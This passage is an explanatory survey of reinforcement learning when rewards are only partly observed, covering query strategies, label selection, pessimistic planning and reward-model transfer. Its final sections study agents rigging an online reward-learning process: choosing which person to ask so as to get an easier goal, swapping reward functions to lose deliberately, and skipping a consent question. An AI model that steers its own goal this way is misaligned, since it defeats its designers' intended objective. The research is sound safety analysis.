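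Instead of assuming the most favourable world, a Thompson sampling agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that world. In some draws the coin on the right is larger, so the agent sometimes walks right. But it treats the rewards in the drawn world as known, so pushing the button would only reduce its total reward. It collects the large coin without seeing its value, so its beliefs about the coins don't change, and after a thousand episodes it still goes left as often as it did at first.

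Schulze and Evans say both rules fail because they plan as if a guess about the world were known to be correct, and an agent that knows its world has no reason to query. Both rules can still be useful for choosing ordinary actions. In the experiments above, Krueger and colleagues used Thompson sampling to choose actions and a separate rule for queries.

Q-learning with random exploration sometimes queries by accident. But the true Q-value of an action with a query is always exactly c lower than that of the same action without one. As the learner's Q-values become more accurate, it more consistently chooses not to query, and its queries disappear along with its random actions. Accidental queries were enough for the reward-model learner in the nine-cell grid. In a long corridor, a learner would have to push the button by chance and then walk all the way to the far coin before its random actions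 ran out.

A reward model doesn't solve this problem either. If its poor early estimates also guide exploration, they can steer the agent away from the observations that would correct them.

### Planning over beliefs

Schulze and Evans avoid treating a guess as knowledge by making the agent's belief, a probability distribution over possible transition and reward functions, part of the state. The belief about rewards changes only when the agent makes a query. Planning in this enlarged problem therefore accounts for both effects of a query: it subtracts c from the agent's return now, and it leads to a belief that allows better decisions later. The best policy for the enlarged problem queries in the best way possible given the agent's initial beliefs.

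The enlarged problem is far too big to solve exactly, so they adapted BAMCP, an algorithm from 2012 that samples possible futures. Before each real step, it repeats the following many times:

1. It draws a possible world from the agent's current belief.
2. It simulates a future in that world, choosing among ordinary actions with and without a query. It favours choices that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
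3. When it reaches a future it has not explored before, it lets a simple Q-learner play out the remaining steps.
4. It adds the resulting return to the averages of all the choices that led there.

With unlimited simulations, this method finds the best policy, but with a realistic number it hardly ever queries, because of a circular dependency that Schulze and Evans describe. The agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher simulated returns, which requires the simulation to use the answers. But the simple Q-learner learns only from real rewards, which it has only if the agent has already queried. Before then, even if one option gives a reward in all ten simulated queries, the Q-learner is just as likely to pick the other option next.

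Their own version, BAMCP++, changes two things. The Q-learner keeps learning inside each simulation, so it can use the answer to a query as soon as it is simulated. The search also gathers several simulated results at a new point before comparing the choices there, so one unlucky simulation doesn't rule out a query.

BAMCP and BAMCP++ were tested on a bandit with two options that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, at c = 0.5, with 200,000 simulations per step. In runs of 30 steps, where the best policy certainly queries at the start, BAMCP almost never queried and did little better than choosing at random. In runs longer than about 15 steps, BAMCP++ performed nearly as well as an agent that always takes the better option and makes up to three queries. In shorter runs, a query is worthwhile only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures contain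 mistakes. With 15 steps, the search still rated not querying as better after 100,000 simulations.

In Late Fork with two corridor steps, BAMCP++ queried at the fork and almost never in the corridor. Schulze and Evans then compared it with two simpler rules on larger tasks. First-N queries each state-action pair on the first N visits. The other rule adapts the mind-changing cost heuristic and queries while the best return still possible exceeds the current one by enough to offset a preset number of queries. The table shows average total returns. The best possible return in the fork worlds is 1 per episode.

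| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random worlds | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 4 corridor steps, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork, 4 corridor steps, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The random worlds had five states and three actions each. BAMCP++ earned more there than First-N without querying more, which suggests that it chose better steps to query. But First-N did better than BAMCP++ in all four fork worlds with 50 episodes. The last task in the table is up to 250 steps long, so the same number of simulations covers a much smaller share of its possible futures. First-N wastes queries in the corridor of Late Fork, but the four corridor steps add a fixed penalty of 4 × N × 0.5 = 2N, which a longer run spreads over more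 episodes.

The tasks also suited First-N. Every reward was 0 or 1, so no reward was much noisier than another, and the researchers had tuned N on similar worlds. If some rewards varied a thousand times as much as others, a single N would be too small for the noisy ones or larger than necessary for the rest. Even so, a simple rule that guarantees queries can outperform a sophisticated one that queries only if its simulations show that querying helps.

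### Heading for whatever the agent has tried least

Parisi and colleagues take a different approach and keep rewards out of exploration altogether. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, where the state includes the monitor's state and the action includes any request. The least-tried pair becomes its goal. At step t the agent computes

β = log t / N(goal)

where N(goal) is the number of times it has tried that pair. If β is above a threshold, it heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Since every costly button and every request belongs to some pair, the agent eventually tries them all, however bad they look.

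The agent uses ordinary Q-learning to learn a separate table for reaching each possible goal, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. It can always see this reward, even when it receives ⊥ for the real one, because it always knows where it is and what it did. Parisi and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from any state to any other, it tries every pair infinitely often while the share of its time spent exploring falls to zero. Combined with a reward model and the earlier conditions on the monitor, the method finds the best policy in the limit.

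Experiments compared the new method with five other ways of exploring in eight small worlds, over 100 training runs. Each world was tested with all rewards visible and with five different monitors. All the learners used a reward model. When every reward was visible and nothing was random, optimism did best, as expected. Even when a monitor just hid half of the nonzero rewards at random, optimism settled on inferior policies. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every world and monitor. Its advantage was not significant in River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent backwards.

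These scores come from testing the learned policy separately, so they leave out the penalties the agent received while learning. On an empty six-by-six grid where each request carried a penalty of 0.2, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps. Its penalties added up to around 1,500, while a coin was worth at most 1.

The agent was also far from the point where it would stop exploring. With the threshold of 0.01 that Parisi and colleagues used, it stops exploring at step 15,000 only if it has tried every pair about 960 times. The grid has at least 288 pairs (36 cells, four moves, with and without a request), so this would take more than 275,000 steps. Counting visits also doesn't distinguish useful queries from useless ones, so in Late Fork the agent would ask in the corridor as often as at the fork. The method is a good way to make sure the agent asks, but a poor one when it needs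 to limit its queries. Parisi and colleagues suggest that an agent with a model of the monitor could instead plan which rewards to observe, for example those it has seen least often.

### Which labels help most

In all these experiments, the agent has to reach a step before it can ask about it, so the effect of choosing queries well is hard to separate from the effect of exploring well. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, separated the two by starting with a fixed set of recorded steps without rewards. A selection rule picks a limited number of states, the researchers fill in the rewards for those states, and an algorithm learns a policy from the partly labelled data. They used ten simulated worlds, from a 16-node graph to simplified Atari games.

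The experiments in the small worlds searched for the best set of states to label by training a policy on each candidate set and measuring its true return. They compared this search with three rules that use no such feedback. The first samples states in proportion to how often they occur in the records, and the second picks states at random. The third, guided selection, starts with frequently visited states and gradually shifts to states that lead to the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives the average returns when 10% of states had labels.

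| World | Best set | Guided | Often visited | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Tree | 17.1 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| TwoRooms | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TwoRooms-Trap | 1.0 | −58.5 | −59.4 | −46.9 |
| CliffWalk | −96 | −1,249 | −1,262 | −1,157 |

In Tree, the best 10% of labels achieved nearly the full return of 17.8, so a few well-chosen rewards can be enough. None of the simple rules came close with that many labels. Adding one state at a time, always the one that helped most, matched the exhaustive search. But this requires testing many policies under the true rewards, which a designer short of feedback can seldom do.

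Chaudhari and colleagues then found that many states in the best sets lay on paths to high returns. In Graph, the first choice was the goal. In worlds with randomness, the sets also included states near good paths, which help the agent recover after a slip. In worlds with hazards, they included penalty states early on, or states next to the hazard.

The best states to label overlap with the highest-reward states but aren't always the same. In TwoRooms, where only the goal has a reward, the two nearly coincide because only the goal's label adds information. In Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle, about 15% of states were chosen for labelling by how often they occurred. These captured a total reward of about 61,000, compared with 10,000 for random sets, and led to better play. This is consistent with labels in rewarding states being useful, but the better play could also be because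 frequently visited states cover more of the records.

These findings depend on the learning algorithm recording every missing reward as 0, a choice that earlier sections have shown to be hazardous. Labelling a state whose reward really is 0 therefore changes nothing, while labelling one with a large reward or penalty changes a lot, so states with extreme rewards were bound to look important. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the tests with an algorithm that copies the recorded behaviour wherever it has no label. Most of the comparisons gave the same result, but in TwoRooms-Trap the order reversed at the 10% budget, with guided selection at −55.9 and random selection at −62.9.

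### Uncertain rewards on the way to good states

A learner with a reward model can also benefit from discovering that a reward is 0, and it can use one answer to estimate many other rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies label selection for such a learner. The learner's reward model is deliberately pessimistic. It lowers each estimate by a margin that grows with σ, the model's uncertainty about that reward.

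For worlds in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, they proved that, with high probability,

loss ≤ (a term fixed by the records) + [2α / (1 − γ)] × √(average of σ² over the steps the best policy takes)

The loss is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, and α scales the pessimistic margin. Labels can reduce only the second term, by reducing uncertainty where the best policy goes. Uncertainty elsewhere does less harm because the pessimistic model makes unknown places look bad, so the agent avoids them without having to see their penalties. A learner that records missing rewards as 0 lacks this protection, which is one reason the most useful labels for it may include penalties.

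Nobody knows in advance where the best policy goes, so their method, SURE, makes a guess and keeps updating it. It gives each unlabelled step the score

ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

where ρ is high if the current policy tends to get from that step to the states it currently values most. SURE labels the step with the highest score, refits the reward model, learns a new policy and repeats.

The table shows the share of distinct recorded states that had to be labeled before the learned policy reached 95% of the return it would have with every state labeled. The maze records contain two and four million steps, and those for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, contain 200,000. Each figure is based on 50 training runs.

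| Task | SURE | ρ only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

The rule in the column for ρ alone comes closest to querying in favourable states. It beat random selection in all three tasks but needed roughly six to seventeen times as many labels as SURE. Zhang and colleagues explain that the current policy may favour the wrong places, and querying only on the way to those places is a slow way to discover the mistake. In maze examples, the most useful labels lay along the route to the goal when existing labels were spread widely, and in unexplored areas when existing labels were bunched together.

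A weakness of SURE is that in Late Fork it would request labels for corridor rewards that can't change any decision. The best policy takes every corridor step, so uncertainty about the corridor counts towards the bound, and ρ is also high there because the corridor leads to the valued states. The bound is still correct, but it includes this harmless uncertainty.

Researchers who study learning from human comparisons also warn against asking only about what already looks good. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, studied how to choose pairs of language-model answers for people to compare. They argue for covering a wide variety of answers and choosing pairs with moderate differences in reward, which may not contain the best answers. Heo et al. (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*,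 report that choosing queries only for their closeness to the current policy's behaviour can make the guidance too local and the learner's value estimates too high.

The opposite habit, asking when things go badly, is not clearly better. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), a simulated robot arm asked for help only when its progress stalled or reversed. It learned to pick up a cube every time with about half as many requests as an arm that always asked, but so did an arm that asked at random. The task was easy, and the helper supplied a corrective action instead of just a reward, so the result is only weak evidence about when to ask for a reward alone.

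### Telling useful questions from flattering ones

A designer can better judge whether an agent is gaming its evaluation by looking at what happens when it meets the same good step again. Querying mostly along successful runs isn't enough to show gaming.

In the simplest case for SURE, each state-action pair has its own independent reward estimate. If the settings give σ² = 1 before any labels, then σ² = 1/(1 + n) after n labels for that pair, and the uncertainty factor in the score is 1/(n + 2). This factor falls from 0.5 to 0.33 after one label and to 0.08 after ten, so SURE moves its queries to other pairs even if this one is still the best in the environment. By contrast, for a learner that records ⊥ as 0, the gain from asking is E[r] − c, which does not change with the number of visits.

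## Rewards that no query can reveal

All the methods so far assume that the agent can see each reward that matters at least some of the time. But the owner may never be home in the evening, or a designer may train an agent in one place and deploy it in another where nobody gives feedback. Some rewards then stay hidden no matter how often the agent asks. Parisi and colleagues left this problem open.

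### Why no learner can be sure of the best policy

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that can go right, up or left. Right leads to a snake, and up leads to gold bars. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which, no matter how often it goes there.

In a later experiment in the same paper, the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and the snake −10. With these values, we can work out what the missing information costs. The agent's observations are the same whether left leads to the chest or to the snake, so any learner goes left equally often in both cases. Call that share of its choices p, and suppose it goes up the rest of the time. Compared with the best choice, its average loss is

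- 0.9 (1 − p) if left leads to the chest
- 10.1 p if left leads to the snake

The larger of the two losses is smallest when p is about 0.08, where both are about 0.83. Every learner therefore loses at least about 0.83 per choice in one of the two cases, and it learns nothing more about the left-hand path however many choices it makes.

An agent can sometimes find the best policy even if some rewards are always hidden. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a monitored process solvable if a single policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. The process is unsolvable if there is no such policy, and hopeless if any policy might be the best one, as when the agent never sees a reward. By this definition, a hidden reward in the corridor of Late Fork is harmless, because every policy collects it. *Model-Based Exploration* uses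 a stricter definition and calls a process unsolvable if even one reward can never be seen.

### Planning for the worst world

An agent that can't be sure of the best policy can still pursue the minimax objective, which is to choose the policy with the highest return in the worst world consistent with the evidence. The worlds consistent with the evidence share the real world's states, actions, transitions, monitor and visible rewards, but each hidden reward can be anything from r_min to r_max, the lowest and highest possible rewards.

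Lowering a reward never raises any policy's return, so the world in which every hidden reward equals r_min is the worst one for every policy. The agent can plan for that world as if it were an ordinary MDP. In the example, it assigns going left a reward of −10 and goes up for the gold. If no rewards are hidden, the only possible world is the real one, and the objective is ordinary total return.

Under the minimax objective, the agent assumes r_min only for actions whose reward it can never see under any condition of the monitor. Recording a very low number for every ⊥, by contrast, led the household robot to query on every step. The minimax agent has no reason to keep asking because, like the reward-model learner, it applies what it learned in front of its owner to the empty house too. It also gains nothing by going where nobody can see it, because it treats an unfamiliar action there as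 the worst possible one.

### Telling "not yet seen" from "never seen"

At first, a learner does not know which rewards it can never observe. If it is optimistic about everything it hasn't seen, it keeps trying to observe those rewards. If it is pessimistic from the start, it may give up on rewards it would have observed after a few more tries. Monitored MBIE-EB, the algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration*, handles this by switching between two kinds of episode.

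In an "optimize" episode, the agent plans with these estimates of the environment's rewards, where N is the number of times it has seen the reward of a given state and action:

- average reward seen + βᵉ/√N, if N is above 0
- r_min, if N is 0

The term βᵉ/√N is a bonus for rewards the agent has seen only a few times, and βᵉ sets its size. Similar bonuses apply to the monitor's rewards and the transitions.

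In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the real rewards and plans with an artificial one that pays for revealing something new. Suppose it has tried an action n times under the same conditions and has never seen its environment reward. The main part of the artificial reward is then the highest plausible chance that the next try will reveal it:

u(n) = 1 − e^(−β/n)

If the chance were u(n), a run of n blanks would have probability e^(−β). With β = 3, this probability is about 5%, and u(n) falls from 0.95 after one blank to 0.14 after 20 and 0.03 after 100. Once the agent has seen the reward, this part of the bonus drops to zero.

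The algorithm therefore never classifies a reward as permanently hidden, but its incentive to check keeps shrinking. It needs to keep checking when the monitor reveals rewards on only 5% of tries, because the probability that 20 tries in a row reveal nothing is then 36%, falling to 0.6% for 100 tries.

The number of observe episodes also grows slowly. In the experiments, it could not exceed the base-1.005 logarithm of the number of episodes so far. Under this limit, the agent spends roughly its first 1,460 episodes only observing, but no more than about 1,850 of its first 10,000.

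The agent is not cautious while it learns, though its final policy is. In an observe episode, it will walk into a snake if that might reveal a reward. It may also repeat a harmful action many times because nobody can see the result, so a household robot might spill the water again and again.

The agent also stops being pessimistic as soon as it has seen a reward once, so pessimism does not protect it from a monitor that hides only the bad outcomes of an action, as with the full bucket.

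### How well the method works

The paper's bound on learning time, which grows with 1/ρ, counts the steps on which the agent's policy falls more than ε short of the best possible return in the worst world. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their number is at most

|S| |A| H / [ ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ ]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is again the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. Rewards that can never be seen don't affect ρ, so the bound holds with or without them. The bound is far too loose to predict learning times, since the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion when γ = 0.99. The experiments used hand-tuned settings instead of the theoretical ones.

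The main test with hidden rewards was Bottleneck, a grid with gold bars, a treasure chest and snakes. Some cells gave a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. The monitor worked like the one in Button. Over 30 training runs, Monitored MBIE-EB reached the minimax policy both when the monitor always worked and when it revealed rewards on only 5% of steps. In the 5% version, the algorithm needed 30% fewer steps on average if the researchers told it in advance how the monitor worked.

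The comparison method, from *Beyond Optimism*, directs the agent toward whatever it has tried least. It kept visiting the hidden cells because its reward model started at random values near 0 and no observation ever corrected them. When the researchers started the model at −10 instead, this method could also approach the minimax policy, although it learned more slowly. A pessimistic starting value is therefore enough to keep an agent out of hidden cells eventually, but the new algorithm also explores more efficiently.

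The researchers also tested the algorithm with parts removed. Without pessimism, the agent visited the hidden cells endlessly. Without observe episodes, it did well when the monitor always worked but failed when the monitor worked only 5% of the time, because it gave up too early on rewards it could have seen.

On 48 benchmarks from earlier work, Monitored MBIE-EB beat the comparison method in 43 and matched it in the other five. All the rewards in those benchmarks can be observed, so the results are good evidence of efficient exploration but do not test the pessimism. Bottleneck does test it, but under ideal conditions, because the hidden cells are worth −10, exactly what the agent assumes. The agent would have avoided those cells even if they had held high rewards. As in the tests in *Beyond Optimism*, the scores also leave out whatever the agent lost while learning.

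### Carrying rewards from seen places to unseen ones

An agent that stores rewards in a table has to learn the reward for washing a plate in the kitchen separately from the reward for washing one in the bathroom. Parisi and colleagues asked whether a robot that gets feedback when it spills water while washing dishes could learn that spilling is also bad near the plants, even if nobody ever watches it water them.

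*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tested this kind of transfer in the plant-watering grid described earlier, using a neural network as the reward model. In the "half-room" version, the monitor shows every reward in the left half of the room and none in the right half, and the robot cannot request the hidden ones. Both halves contain the same number of plants, but the researchers trained the reward model only on data from the left half.

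The robot learned to water plants in both halves and earned about the same reward in each. The researchers measured how well the reward model transferred to unmonitored cases by dividing its average squared error there by its error in monitored cases. A ratio near 1 means the model predicts hidden rewards as well as visible ones, and over ten training runs it was 1.004 ± 0.013. A learner that recorded unseen rewards (⊥) as 0 watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor. One that skipped updates for unseen rewards watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls. Rewards in both halves fell when the robot's training continued past five to seven million steps.

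The transfer probably works because a dry plant looks much the same on both sides, apart from the position of the walls. The robot's view is centred on its own position, and the reward model doesn't receive the monitor's state as an input.

This does not refute the impossibility argument. If the owner disliked watered plants on the right, the robot would have seen exactly the same rewards and behaved the same way. It succeeds because the network assigns similar rewards to situations that look similar, and such situations do have similar rewards in this room.

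The study then broke that assumption by adding four cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus earns −1, but the robot never observes that reward. The network could tell the two types of plant apart, since three numbers encode the type: 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus. The robot still watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, because it had no evidence that the difference mattered.

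The reported error ratio for this room is 2.05 × 10⁹, with an uncertainty more than 30,000 times as large (6.83 × 10¹³). The ratio is uninformative because the error on monitored cases had become so small that dividing by it gave almost arbitrary results. The underlying errors are easier to interpret. The model's error on cacti stayed high throughout training, while its error on monitored plants approached zero. A designer could not calculate the ratio or the error on cacti outside a simulation, because both require knowing the hidden rewards.

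### What caution about uncertain rewards changes

A cautious agent can use the network's predictions where they seem reliable and distrust them elsewhere. To estimate reliability, the study trained 500 reward models on the same monitored data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The method repeatedly draws ten models at random and trains the policy on the average of the k models under which the policy does worst. Setting k = 10 averages all ten, while k = 1 uses only the most pessimistic one.

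The test was a "botanical garden" where the robot could see the rewards for watering both plants and cacti in the monitored half. The unmonitored half also contained types of plants it had never encountered. The table shows the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs.

| What the robot watered | One reward model | Average of 10 | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
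| Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar type 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar type 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar type 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The single reward model led the robot to water the unfamiliar type 1, 0, 0 about as often as ordinary plants. The paper suggests that the network treated this type as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code. No policy watered the other two unfamiliar types.

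The cautious policies watered the unfamiliar type about a fifth as often, but about 85% of the drop came from averaging ten models instead of using one. The single-model figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Adding pessimism to the averaging cut waterings of the unfamiliar type by a further 39% and waterings of ordinary plants by about 12%. These are counts of waterings, so they show that the robot became more careful but not that it earned more reward.

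Disagreement between models is also an imperfect warning, since 500 networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In the garden, the networks had learned from the monitored cacti that some plants should not be watered. The room with hidden cacti would be a harder test, because the training data there include no such type of plant. The study used the cautious method only in the garden.

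### When pessimism costs more than it saves

Suppose a hidden action earns g if it is good and b if it is bad, and the best visible alternative earns f, which lies between them. If p is now the agent's probability that the action is good, taking it is worthwhile on average when

p > (f − b) / (g − b)

A minimax agent never takes the action, whatever p is. The table shows how confident the agent would have to be before avoiding the action became a mistake.

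| Hidden action | f | g | b | Worth taking if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left, to a chest or a snake | 0.1 | 1 | −10 | 92% |
| Carry plates in an unseen room, safely or with a spill | 0 | 2 | −10 | 83% |
| Water an unmonitored plant or cactus | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% |

Pessimism is hard to improve on in the first case, where an agent that always goes up loses at most 0.9 per choice, close to the 0.83 that no learner can avoid. In the last case, the same agent can lose 1 per choice, while choosing by coin toss would lose 0.5 on average whether the object was a plant or a cactus.

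In the plant-watering half-room, a minimax agent with a table would expect −1 for every step in the right half, so it would stay out and give up about half the available reward. The network's guess is clearly better there. In the room with hidden cacti, the robot waters plants and cacti about equally often, so its gains and losses on the right roughly cancel and it would do about as well by staying out. If watering a cactus earned −10 instead, staying out would be much better.

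The minimax objective is even more restrictive because r_min is the lowest reward anywhere in the environment. If a snake gives a reward of −10, the agent also assumes −10 for dusting a shelf in an unseen room. Three unseen steps in a corridor count as −30 before discounting, so the agent won't cross it to reach a visible reward of 20. Standing still out of sight also counts as −10, so a robot in an unseen room leaves by the quickest route, even in the middle of a useful job.

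A designer who knows more than the agent can reduce this loss by setting a separate lower limit for each kind of action. If the limit is −0.5 for dusting and similarly mild for walking, the corridor and the shelf are no longer assigned the snake's −10. The designer could also make the hidden rewards visible briefly, for example by putting a camera in the room. If the rewards are fixed, the agent needs to see each one only once. In the half-room, this would be worth doing if it cost less than half of the total reward the robot would go on to earn.

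## When the choice of question changes the goal

In every example so far, spilling water was worth −10 whether or not the robot asked about it, and asking could only reveal that reward. But when designers can't write down the reward function, they often let the agent learn it from people's answers, sometimes while it is acting. The answers then determine which reward function the agent is judged by, so an agent that chooses its questions may also have some choice over its goal.

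In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when the choice of question changes the goal. Their results are mainly theorems, with some experiments in a grid of twelve squares.

### A child asks one parent for career advice

A child choosing between two careers asks one parent which is right. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child treats the answer as final. "Banker" gives the child the reward function R_B, under which it receives 10 because success in banking comes easily in this example. "Doctor" gives it R_D, under which it receives 1. A reward function here scores a whole history, meaning everything the agent did and observed, rather than a single action.

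The learning process, written ρ, is the rule that turns histories into reward functions. The child follows the same rule throughout, but the rule's properties depend on the child's prior, which is its beliefs about the parents before it asks.

| The child's prior | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
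| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the child only learns from the answer which of two worlds it lives in. Under the second, the parents disagree half the time, in which case the choice of parent determines the child's career. The child can't exploit this because it doesn't know which parent would say what, so it expects 5.5 from asking either. Under the third prior, it asks its mother and gets 10 instead of 1, choosing its own goal and learning nothing from her answer.

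### Both properties in symbols

Let μ be an environment, ξ the agent's prior over environments, π its policy and h a complete history. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities of reward functions to each environment so that, for every R and h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The environment determines the reward function, or at least the probability of each possible one, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

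The other property concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average reward function after history h, with each candidate weighted by its probability. If the child is undecided, for instance, the average is ½R_B + ½R_D, which gives every history half its score under each function. A process is unriggable if, from any partial history h_m onwards, the sum

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent's actions can change how certain it becomes, but not the reward function it expects to end up with on average. If the sum depends on π, the process is riggable.

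Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's expected future beliefs about its environment equal its present ones, whatever it plans to do. The child's second prior shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose some rule η fit that case, and consider the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. If the mother says banker, two equally likely worlds remain, including this one, and the child is certain of R_B, so η must assign R_B to both. If the father says doctor, this world is again one of two that remain, and the child is certain of R_D, so η must assign R_D to both. But η cannot assign both reward functions to the same world with certainty.

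Neither property guarantees that the agent learns the right thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, gives the example of an AI that wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it picks a guard at random and takes the answer as true, it learns a real fact about the world, what that guard says, but gets the preference wrong half the time. A more careful AI would first work out which guard is honest and then ask. But it can rig this process. If it is nearly sure that the honest guard will say cake, but death would be easier to bring about, it can stop investigating before it has to commit to cake.

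### A reversed goal with the same average

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process in some ways. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. After the swap, an agent that plays white is rewarded if black wins.

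Whether or not the agent swaps, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Being unriggable fixes how often each reward function comes up, but the agent can still match reward functions to the situations where they are easy to satisfy.

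Rohin Shah describes a more ordinary version in the Alignment Newsletter. A student could get a teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late deadlines for hard ones. The overall mix of deadlines would stay the same, but the student would have much less trouble meeting them.

### How closely the two properties are linked

Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a different set of environments, with the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions fully determine what it observes, is always large enough to construct such a process.

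A later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, describes an equivalent process for the child's second prior. In it, a ghost has already decided on the career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child sees each answer as often as before, but both parents' answers now come from the ghost's decision, which the child can't affect.

The two versions give different results if the child learns more before asking. Suppose it finds its mother's diary and now thinks she will say banker with probability 0.8, while its father is still equally likely to give either answer. Asking her has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the process is now riggable. Finding the ghost's diary instead would change the odds for both parents equally. A process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable therefore depends on a coincidence in the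 agent's beliefs, which will usually disappear when the agent learns something true.

The theorem offers limited reassurance, because the equivalent process leads to the same best policy. In the chess example, the equivalent process's environments include worlds where the coin would land heads if the agent swaps and tails if it does not. The reward function now depends only on the environment, as the definition requires, but the agent still swaps and loses on purpose. The reward functions can also be odd. In one construction for the child, the world where both parents say banker gets 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D, which neither parent proposed. A designer therefore has to check that the agent learns about the intended facts.

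### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable processes have a worse problem. An example is the third prior, under which the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, with 1 deducted from the child's reward for asking its mother, whichever career is right.

| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

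Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. But the child compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor, so it asks its mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it. An agent with a riggable process doesn't always do it, but its candidate reward functions can always be replaced with others, without changing the structure of the learning process, so that the sacrifice becomes its best policy.

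This is a fault only if the loss is certain. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post on the same problem, points out that a good learner may choose a policy that is worse on average for every reward function. Suppose, for illustration, that two reward functions are equally likely to be right, and doing nothing scores 0 under both. If the agent finds out which is right and pursues it, it scores 1 under that function and −2 under the other. The average under each function is then −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing, but the agent should still find out because it always scores 1 under the right function.

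A commenter on that post described a case in which the agent fails to ask a question it should ask. The agent can give a person heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives them the drug without asking, it sees their ecstasy and infers a reward function that assigns 5 to giving without asking and 7 to asking first. If it asks, they refuse, and it infers a function that assigns −1 to giving without asking and 1 to asking first. Asking is better by 2 under both functions, but the agent scores each action with the function it would infer after taking it, so it gives the drug without asking because 5 is more than 1.

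### Using the answer that would have been given

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. The remedy is to refer instead to what someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what the person would have written.

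In general, the designer fixes a default policy π₀ and judges the agent by the reward function that the original process would have produced under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

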